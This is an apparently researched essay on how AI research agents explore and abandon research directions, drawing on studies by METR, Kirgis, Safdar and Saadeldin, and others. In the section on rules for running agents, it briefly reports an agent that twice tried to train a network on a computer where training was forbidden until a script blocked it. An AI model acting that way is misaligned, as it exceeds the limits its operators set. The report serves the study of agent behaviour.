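Competition gives researchers another reason to choose quick projects. Suppose each rival for a prize has a 20% chance of winning it in any year. Against one rival, a one-year project has an 80% chance of finishing first, and a five-year project has a 33% chance. Against five rivals, the chances fall to 33% and 0.4%. If only the winner earns anything, the five-year project has to be worth 2.4 times as much as the one-year project to be equally attractive against one rival, and about 87 times as much against five.

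The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between biologists to work out the structures of proteins. They measured how haste affected the work using a public database that gives each structure an objective quality score. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and teams finished them sooner but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

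Hill and Stein found that the papers of teams beaten to publication received about 20% fewer citations. If losers keep 80% of the credit, the slow project in the example needs to be worth only about 8% more than the quick one, even against five rivals. The biologists they surveyed expected a much larger penalty, so fear of losing may make people rush more than they should. But the beaten teams in the study had nearly finished, and a team beaten with four years of work left might be told to stop.

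A company that owns all its AI research agents does not need to make them compete on speed. But if it gives more computing to whichever agent improves a score first, it again favours quick wins over research that needs long investment.

### When everyone hears the same bad news

Sharing results can make every group abandon a direction at once. Four groups might test a new treatment that helps 60% of patients, when everyone knows that the old one helps 50%. Each group treats ten patients and drops the new treatment if fewer than half of them recover. A group working alone wrongly drops it 17% of the time. If the groups pool their results and apply the same rule to all 40 patients, the chance of wrongly dropping it falls to 7%, but when that happens, all four drop it and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If they worked separately, all four would drop it less than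 one time in a thousand.

*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses computer simulations of scientists learning from experiments. In some settings, a community was more reliable but took longer to reach a conclusion when its members knew less about their colleagues' results.

Isolation makes the opposite error more likely. If the new treatment helps only 40% of patients, the pooled groups wrongly continue with it 13% of the time. When the groups work separately, the chance that at least one wrongly continues with it is 84%.

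*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that, in models, isolating researchers from one another helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small experiments and little difference between the options. A company running thousands of agents may have so much data that chance seldom misleads it, but it could still be wrong if all its agents use the same flawed test.

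In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and nearly everyone rejected the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that showed the bacterium poorly. The Greek authorities fined a doctor, John Lykoudis, who was treating ulcers with antibiotics. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. If news of Palmer's result had spread more slowly, it would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to try a different stain.

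### Crowding on familiar topics

Adding researchers to a field does not necessarily spread them across more research directions. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, citations went increasingly to papers that were already famous, and new papers became less likely to join them. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known work. Large fields may also be mature ones whose best ideas are old, which would produce some of the same pattern.

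Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared large and small teams across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, and their work attracted attention immediately. Small teams drew on older ideas and more often produced work that displaced what came before, but recognition came later, if at all. The researchers judged displacement by whether later authors cited a work without citing its sources, a measure that tends to give lower scores to papers with long reference lists. A thousand AI agents might resemble one very large team or many small ones, probably depending on whether they follow a single plan.

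*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the ideas that agents propose. Tang and Yang collected 219,655 ideas, using five agent designs and five language models. Each run started from five papers in one of 155 research areas. They represented every idea as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers, so the agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out. The result held in 11 of 12 scientific fields, with mathematics the exception.

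The agents' ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers. Their average distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those five. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a paper can cite another in passing while being about something else.

Every design included instructions to produce novel ideas. Agent Laboratory, whose instructions called for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", produced ideas that were furthest from the starting papers but also the most tightly clustered of the five. Telling each agent to be original seems to have led them all in similar directions. Most of the language models were small by current standards, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas, so better models may not solve the problem. It is hard to say how many discoveries a gap of 7.5% would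 prevent, since a narrower set of ideas can also be a better one.

### Agents that take the easy gains first

Running more copies of the same agent may add little even when each copy is useful. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them. Agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower ones. Let *λ* be the share within the agents' reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ the rates at which each finds apples. The share left on the tree is

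*λe*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1). The table gives the share of all improvements found.

| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% | 71% |

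Doubling the agents' budget from five units to ten adds almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people. Cunningham and Shetty expect the initial training of large models to have many high apples, because testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of time and money.

In the model, what an agent can achieve is fixed, so it only partly describes directions that take a long time to produce results. Some of these may be beyond an agent's abilities, but others may just need more time than the agent's share of the budget allows.

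METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs both Cunningham and Shetty, turned the idea into a measurement in 2026. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. METR used a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that rewards shorter training time. After interviewing two leading contributors, it estimated very roughly that human researchers spend $2,500 for a 1% improvement. It then gave each of six models a recent record to start from and up to $10,000 to spend on improving it.

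Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. Their final recipes were about 1.5% and 1% faster than the record, respectively. Two older models seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them rearrangements of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted around 70% of the two best models' ideas but thought they were mostly minor tuning. The horizons are very uncertain. The one for Opus 4.8 is $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

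METR's study did not cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out later, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports results for all three in the version of the contest that counts training steps. Fable 5 removed 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the next week or so. Opus 4.8 removed 110 in its first day and 162 in the following two. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, so they had more easy gains available than METR's did. Even so, stopping every agent after a day would have lost at least half of what Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 achieved.

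### What METR found in November 2026

METR's later work gives a more favourable picture of AI research overall. It assessed research at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

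The absence of diminishing returns may still fit the apple-picking model. Cunningham and Shetty predict a jump in progress whenever a new model can reach higher, and frequent releases would make a series of jumps look smooth. A doubling of overall progress is also weak evidence about which directions a laboratory dropped, because it could come entirely from quick wins. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) still thinks that much progress may depend on algorithms that emerge only at new scales, in which case extra research labour could not replace larger training runs. He considers it evidence against this that METR did not foresee any bottleneck.

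Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving quickly at some tasks but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When the models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems that a computer checks immediately, but they have far fewer chances to train it on choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm.

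Agents may therefore improve at spotting quick wins before they improve at spotting directions that take longer to produce results. In the example of 1,000 directions, raising the pass rate for quick ones from 80% to 95% would not eliminate any more of the slow ones, but the slow ones would have to compete with more quick ones for full tests.

### Keeping slow-paying directions in a parallel search

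A laboratory can do better than rescuing failures at random by giving all 926 of them a different, more expensive probe designed for slow-paying directions, such as a test of whether a method's disadvantage shrinks as models grow. If this probe passes half of the good directions and 10% of the bad ones, about 106 will pass. Of these, 13 or 14 will be slow-paying successes, about 13%, which is three times their share among the original survivors. This group is then the best place to run a full test if a slow success is worth more than about 3.4 quick ones, a much lower threshold than 32.

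Such a probe is hard to find. It will take more resources than the original one, and a direction that shows no results until many steps are right would fail it too. But the two probes must wrongly reject directions for different reasons, or repeating the search with the new one will mostly reject the same directions again.

Separating groups of agents can also keep a direction from being abandoned after early bad results. Agents are easier to separate than people because a laboratory controls what each one reads. The groups should use different tests as well as different copies of the same model, but they can still share data and bug reports. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the arrangements that keep scientists exploring can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. A laboratory should therefore set a date in advance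 for pooling the results.

Mixing language models makes the ideas somewhat more diverse. In Tang and Yang's experiment, ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap between the agents and human papers. A laboratory could increase diversity further by assigning each group its own topic or starting literature instead of asking every agent to be original.

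The laboratory should limit the money it sets aside for directions that are slow to show results. In the example, about 16% of the directions that pass the second probe are good, including the few quick ones that the probe recovers. If the laboratory fully tests 20 of these directions and none succeeds, either it was unlucky or its assumptions were too optimistic. With a 16% success rate, 20 failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time. The laboratory should then stop these full tests until somebody has a better probe.

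## How AI research agents decide what to drop

A laboratory can set rules for a whole parallel search, but each agent still chooses which ideas to give up within its own project. Five studies published between June and October 2026 recorded some of these choices. The companies behind most of the models studied have since released newer ones, so the findings may already be out of date.

### Two unpublished research questions

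In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data.

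Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for model usage, a separate GPU budget, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six. An author of each original paper then scored the agent's paper from 1 to 6, as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU set-ups. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because the early results were positive. It had also aimed to show that the traits would affect behaviour it had not trained for, but dropped that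 aim after an early test found nothing. The reviewer, David Africa, attributed much of this failure to the agent's small, homemade training texts, which would mean that the test missed a real effect.

The alarm agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided that no alarm based on the model's internal activity could work and wrote a paper defending that conclusion. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so the agent was right to drop them. Its mistake was to conclude from a few failures that every other signal would fail too, which Nguyen called "proof by example".

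Both agents then kept working on weak papers for too long. The alarm agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a weak rejection. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

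Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents settle too early in pilot runs, so they told these agents not to start writing for 48 hours. A helper agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and both agents still settled early. Longer exploration would not have helped in a rerun of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left when it began testing a candidate at larger scale.

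Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim. No human researcher worked under the same six-day limit, so the study cannot show that agents give up sooner than people would.

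### Returning to whatever had just worked

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026), Safdar and Saadeldin followed one agent, whose model they do not name, for about ten weeks. The agent made about 100 changes to the design of an image-recognition network, one at a time, keeping those that raised accuracy and reversing the rest.

The agent's first change brought 21 of the 27 percentage points it eventually gained on its first set of images. After 13 changes it reached a plateau, where 29 more attempts added only about one point in total. Near the end of the project, on a harder set of images, it found a change that added about a quarter of a point, then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. Its notes included an instruction to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. Whenever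 a bold idea failed, the agent became cautious for several turns, and it never went back to build on a design it had discarded.

Safdar and Saadeldin think that their own workflow caused most of this behaviour. Its keep-or-reverse rule allowed the agent to keep only changes that brought an immediate improvement. The agent could not develop two designs side by side or combine two changes that had each failed alone, which Fable 5 did in the Prime Intellect runs. They attribute the agent's caution after bold attempts failed, and its preference for well-known papers, to the model itself.

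The share of proposals that changed the network's code, and not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76% when the researchers gave the agent access to research literature. This is their main evidence, but they also gave the agent permission to change code and asked it for new mechanisms at the same time. The jump therefore suggests that instructions matter a great deal, but it doesn't show which instruction mattered or how the agent would have behaved under a different keep-or-reverse rule. The researchers acknowledge that one run cannot separate the causes.

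The rule also caused both kinds of error. The agent kept one change that raised accuracy by 0.01 points, or one picture in 10,000, which could easily be luck. It dropped a technique that blends training images because it lowered accuracy when the task had ten kinds of image to recognise. With 100 kinds, the same technique raised accuracy by about 0.8 points, but the agent retested it only after a human told it to retune its settings for the new task.

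### Early stopping and misleading memories

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in June and July, running each model three times on each of 36 tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 spent little more than an hour per task on average and often seemed to stop with useful time left.

| Model | Average rounds scored | Share of best score reached in first round | Average final score, from 0 to 1 |
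|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.6 | 53% | 0.74 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1 | 45% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 84% | 0.65 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually started well and then made only one or two more attempts. GPT-5.5 started with a lower score but kept improving and finished with almost the same score as Gemini. GLM-5.2 made the most attempts without getting the best results, so persistence alone does not explain success.

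Li and colleagues also measured whether agents benefit from remembering their failures. About halfway through a run, they gave the current solution to a fresh copy of the agent with no notes or memory, then compared the copy's next version of the solution with the original agent's. Six of the seven models did better on average with their memory intact. GPT-5.5's memory, for example, kept it from repeating a sorting method that had already scored poorly.

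Memory did harm when the agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from a test. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a stronger algorithm once, found it slow and dropped it. With that test in memory, the agent stayed with a weaker method. A copy without the memory tried the stronger algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original. The original had attributed the slowness to the algorithm rather than to its own poor implementation. Fable 5.1 may have made a similar mistake in InnovationEval when it gave up on a method known to work.

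### Refusing to let an agent stop

An agent that treats its task as finished will not reread its instructions to check. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) therefore puts the decision to stop in a separate program. In the paper's June study, an agent running on GPT-5.5 tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. When the agent finished a test or went idle, the program sent a summary of the evidence to another copy of GPT-5.5 acting as a judge. The program could then reopen the run and tell the agent to continue.

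In two logged cases, the agent tried to stop but was not allowed to. In one, it had to try combinations it had skipped, and the run still ended with the original model as its answer. In the other, it had tried to stop with a candidate whose score differed from the original model's by no more than noise. Adding a paragraph to the prompt to encourage ideas from other fields did not prevent the agent from stopping after one shallow pass.

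The outside judge also improved the choice between two candidates whose overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767, were too close to separate them. It rejected the higher-scoring one because that candidate cut accuracy in a northern forest region by 0.086, while the other cut it by only 0.004.

The program did not clearly lead to better ideas. One of the strongest candidates came from a run without it, and Srinivasan and Paragiri do not report how often the program changes the outcome. The run that ended with the original model was still useful because the extra search made its negative result more convincing.

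### Making agents commit to a direction

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested a stricter approach in October with a system called Station. Six agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, choose their own directions and read one another's papers over 300 turns. One agent becomes a supervisor, which makes the others commit to a direction for at least 60 turns and refuses almost every request to leave early. Every 50 turns, each agent also has to review its work as an outside expert would. In this review, it may have to write a 60-turn plan or consider whether it has written off a whole method after one run.

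Du and Chung gave Station the questions from three published papers but withheld the papers' findings and internet access. Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent directs the others, rediscovered 15.4% with the same total experiment time.

They then removed both the supervisor and the reviews for one of the tasks, finding out whether a game-playing program makes plans. The share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67 turns to 55.5. The loss was especially large for findings that required agents to build on their earlier results. But Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered only 6.1% on this task, so most of Station's lead came from other parts of its design.

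This is the best evidence in the five studies that making agents persist can help, though it comes from three runs of each version on one task. Chung also co-wrote the paper behind that task. All three questions came from successful papers, so the agents were searching where somebody had already found something, like the diver in a version of Deep Sea that always has treasure. The test could not measure the harm of committing 60 turns to a bad direction. That harm could be large, because one of the game-playing paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' other proposals and gave three-quarters of them only 1 or 2 out of 5. Committing to one of those would use at least 40% of an agent's turns, because each agent is replaced after at most 150.

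### Rules for running research agents

The table compares design choices for someone running such agents. "Proposed" means only that none of these five studies tested the idea.

| Design choice | Status | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum exploration time that a helper can waive | Tested by Kirgis and colleagues | Both agents still settled early |
| Fixed commitment with regular reviews | Tested together by Du and Chung | More findings on one task |
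| Outside program that can refuse a stop | Tried by Srinivasan and Paragiri | More search in two cases |
| Regular check for a plateau, then a larger change | Tested with other rules by Li and colleagues | Higher scores on related tasks, no clear gain on unrelated ones |
| Written lessons from earlier tasks | Tested by Li and colleagues | Average scores rose for four models, barely changed for one and fell for two |
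| Several designs developed side by side | Proposed by Safdar and Saadeldin | Station's agents worked separately, but nobody isolated the effect |
| Budget reserved for ambitious attempts | Proposed by Safdar and Saadeldin | None |
| Outside review before an agent closes any direction | Proposed | None |

Software should enforce a minimum exploration time, because agents can forget or ignore instructions during a long run. Safdar and Saadeldin had this problem when their agent twice tried to train a network on a computer where training was forbidden, and they solved it with a script that blocked the command. The rule should also require a test that could have detected a worthwhile effect, because an agent could otherwise wait 48 hours without running one.

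An agent that kept several designs alive could return to an older one when the leading design stopped improving. Each design would need its own budget, and the agent would need a set date for comparing them. Otherwise it may work only on the current leader.

Once progress has slowed, an agent can reserve some attempts for unfamiliar ideas and lose very little. During the architecture agent's plateau, 29 attempts gained a total of about one point. Using every fifth attempt to try a new mechanism would have replaced about six of them and sacrificed about 0.2 points on average. The same rule would have sacrificed more at the start, when most changes were working.

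A log of failures should record the scope of each one, as in the checklist for negative results, so that agents don't conclude from one slow implementation that the algorithm is slow. Most agents should keep the log, since memory usually helped, but a laboratory could also give a few fresh agents the current solution without it. Those agents may retry something that the others wrongly dropped.

An outside reviewer needs the power to change what the agent does next. The alarm agent's AI reviewer warned that six failed signals did not rule out every other signal, but the agent was free to finish the paper anyway. Srinivasan and Paragiri's program, by contrast, could reopen a run. Before an agent closes a direction, a reviewer with that power could ask for the one missing test most likely to change the decision. The laboratory should fix the number of extensions in advance, because a reviewer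 that can always demand another test could keep a bad direction going indefinitely.

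## Whether cheap AI labour makes long research bets more common or rarer

A long research bet is a programme that needs years of work before anyone can tell whether it will succeed. As AI research agents get cheaper, a laboratory can more easily afford to keep one working on such a programme, so it might make more long bets. But cheap agents also produce many more quick projects, which compete with the long ones for computers, equipment and human attention.

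### Why long bets could become more common

A long research bet can damage a scientist's career. In Manso's model, an employer who wants exploration may have to pay for early failures and promise not to dismiss people, because it cannot see whether a worker explored or avoided work. An AI agent has no career to protect, and the employer can log everything it tried. This removes most of the reason for such an expensive contract, though agents often stop exploring early anyway.

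Agents can also do years of work in weeks. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Nine days after that release, Axiom published a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which it describes in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

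Cheap AI labour should make it more common to recheck other people's proofs, a job few mathematicians would spend a career on. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe one such project, carried out by AI agents. But the agents started from a blueprint of a proof that experts already accepted, so the project was not a bet on an unproven idea. They did have to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, and a problem in one published argument required a different route.

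A search for an algorithm that most experts believe impossible would be closer to a long bet. A young computer scientist who spent years on it would risk their career, while a company that assigned it to AI agents would risk only computing time. Most such searches would probably fail, so the company would need enough computing to run many of them.

Computers can check both kinds of result. The group-theory project contained about two million definitions and theorems, and Lean could accept or reject each one, so the agents could find mistakes before the end. A search for a new algorithm gives less feedback along the way, but a computer can still check the finished proof. Few long-term research directions outside mathematics and software have results that can be checked this quickly and reliably.

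### How much of the cost is labour

If labour is a share *s* of a programme's cost and its price falls by a factor of *k*, the total cost falls to 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its original level.

| Labour's share of the original cost | Total if labour is 10 times cheaper | Total if labour is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 60% |
| 70% | 37% | 31% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 6% |

If labour became 100 times cheaper, a funder could run almost 17 programmes for the current price of one where labour is 95% of the cost, but fewer than two where it is 40%. Labour makes up a high share of the cost of pure mathematics. Its share is often lower in medical research, because patients, animals and equipment cost the same whoever designs the experiment.

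Much of the cost of AI development is also not labour. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing several well-known models, with most of the rest going to hardware. Making labour 100 times cheaper would therefore still leave 51–71% of the cost. Experiments account for much of the computing. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a minority of it on the final training runs of released models.

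Agents can be expensive. The price of each task may be falling, but researchers are giving agents far more tasks. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. In November, OpenAI gave a figure of $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day.

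When one project gives up computing power, others soon use it. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run experiments on its Astra model. The following week, the number of GPUs assigned to this work fell by 59%, but researchers increased GPU use on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A manager who wants to protect a long project therefore has to turn down people who could use the same machines today.

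Agents make long bets harder to justify by supplying more good quick projects. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 20 equal-sized projects, and its quick ideas are spread evenly in value between 0 and 1. If it has 40 quick ideas and funds the best 20, the worst of those is worth about 0.5. If agents raise the number of ideas to 400, the worst one funded is worth about 0.95, so a long bet has to be worth nearly twice as much as before to replace it. The balance might not change if agents also proposed ten times as many good long bets. It is uncertain whether they would, since Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas stay close to the papers they start from.

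### How much agents speed up research now

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In the company's September figures, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful longer tasks, which would take a person four to eight hours.

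A long programme needs many such tasks to go right. If an agent completes each task 46% of the time and nobody corrects its failures, it will complete five in a row only 2% of the time. With a 79% success rate on each task, it would complete all five 31% of the time. A person who checks each task and sends back the failures can avoid most of this loss, but then the programme can go only as fast as that person can check. OpenAI's staff still decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write.

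The best independent evidence on a whole laboratory is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and took no payment from it. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

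Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If every part of a ten-year programme sped up equally, the programme would take about six years. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and long bets often include work that nobody can specify well. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders also cannot check what might slow progress next.

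### Whether to wait for faster agents

Expecting faster agents is a reason to put off a long programme. Suppose a programme would take ten years at today's speed, and agents will double that speed in two years. A team that waits two years and then works at double speed will finish in year seven, three years before a team that starts now and never changes its methods.

In general, waiting *w* years for work to become *k* times as fast saves time if

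*w* < *T*(1 − 1/*k*)

where *T* is how long the programme would take today. For a ten-year programme and a doubling of speed, the limit is five years. For a one-year project it is only six months. A manager who reasons this way will start the one-year project today and postpone the ten-year one.

This argument is flawed because a team can start now and switch to the faster agents when they arrive. After two years it has eight years of work left, which takes four years at double speed, so it finishes in year six. The table also shows a programme in which six of the ten years, assumed to come first, cannot be sped up, for instance because doctors must follow patients.

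| Plan | Finishes if all the work can be sped up | Finishes if six years cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and never switch | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| Start in two years at double speed | Year 7 | Year 10 |
| Start now and switch after two years | Year 6 | Year 8 |

Waiting can still save money. Suppose a year's worth of work costs one unit now and half a unit in two years. The first programme in the table would then cost six units if it started now and switched to the lower rate after two years, and five if it waited. The funder would pay 20% more to finish a year earlier, which is worthwhile for some medicines but not for many other things. When part of a programme cannot be sped up, it makes sense to begin that part now and leave the labour-intensive part until agents are cheaper.

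Starting early also lets a team learn by doing. Karikó and Weissman discovered the inflammation problem only by running experiments, and a group that had waited for better tools would not have known to look for it. A team can also find out in two years of early work that a direction is bad, and avoid spending the other eight on it.

The argument for waiting can also be reused every year. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. Anyone who believes that has a reason to postpone almost any labour-intensive programme until then. If the forecast is too early, they can make the same argument in 2028. A funder who waits should therefore name a start date, or a measured speed that will trigger the programme.

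Cheap agents may also make it easier to drop a direction and return to it later. In the earlier example of a small team waiting for a missing technology, preserving the team was worth 6 units because rebuilding it would lose 30. If agents could rebuild the work from good records and lose only 3 units, preserving the team would be worth 0.6. Fewer directions would then be lost for good, even though fewer small teams would survive. This depends on whether the records contain what the team knew, and a lot of laboratory skill never gets written down.

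### Alignment research

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, includes a lot of work that is hard to check. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, but says nobody can assume alignment will keep pace with the rest of AI research.

Suppose a capabilities programme and an alignment programme start together, and each would take ten years without agents. A computer can check the results of nine years of the capabilities work but only five years of the alignment work. If agents make the checkable work ten times as fast and don't speed up the rest, the capabilities programme takes 1.9 years and the alignment programme takes 5.5. Both would finish sooner than without agents, but alignment would finish 3.6 years after capabilities instead of at the same time.

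Managers may widen the gap by moving people and computing power to whatever shows the most progress. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, says that efforts to automate research mostly focus on areas with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. A safety team can quickly score a filter for harmful requests, but it has no such score for a forecast of how a future system might deceive people, which may matter more.

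*TASTE*, from researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, measures whether AI models can judge which safety projects are worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

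| Judge | Agreement with the preferred choice |
|---|---|
| Other experienced researchers | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% |
| Lowest-scoring model | About 41% |

Fable 5, at 60%, was the only one of 19 models to beat chance by more than the expected noise. With that many models, one could score this high by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it rose by the same amount in a second test in which it scored one proposal at a time. The comparison did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

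The models often gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points. An agent with this habit could favour a proposal that does exactly what someone asked over one that questions whether they asked for the right thing.

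The human score of 77% also needs careful interpretation, because Baig and colleagues chose pairs on which one researcher had a clear opinion and measured how often other researchers agreed with it. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts are right. A single reviewer's dislike is therefore a poor reason to drop a safety project, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

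Careful human review is also slow. In this study, four researchers reviewed each proposal, and each spent about ten minutes on it, including discussion. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 proposals would take almost 670 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. Agents can write 1,000 proposals far more quickly, so cheaper AI labour would mostly increase the number waiting for review.

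Alignment research could still gain from cheap labour in areas where results are easy to check. Some alignment research is mostly thinking and writing, which puts it near the bottom of the table of labour shares and would make it very cheap if agents became good at it. Until they do, a laboratory can use agents for the measurable work and have its human researchers use the time saved for the rest. It has to reserve that time deliberately, because a person who supervises agents can easily fill the day with projects that give measurable results by the evening.

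### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of a laboratory's research computing that goes to projects with no result after a year. A result could be a confirmed improvement to a main model or a milestone the project named in advance. If cheap labour encourages long bets, this share should hold steady or rise as agents take over more work. If quick projects are displacing long ones, it should fall, with the largest fall among projects that need a lot of computing, including those whose benefits appear only at scale.

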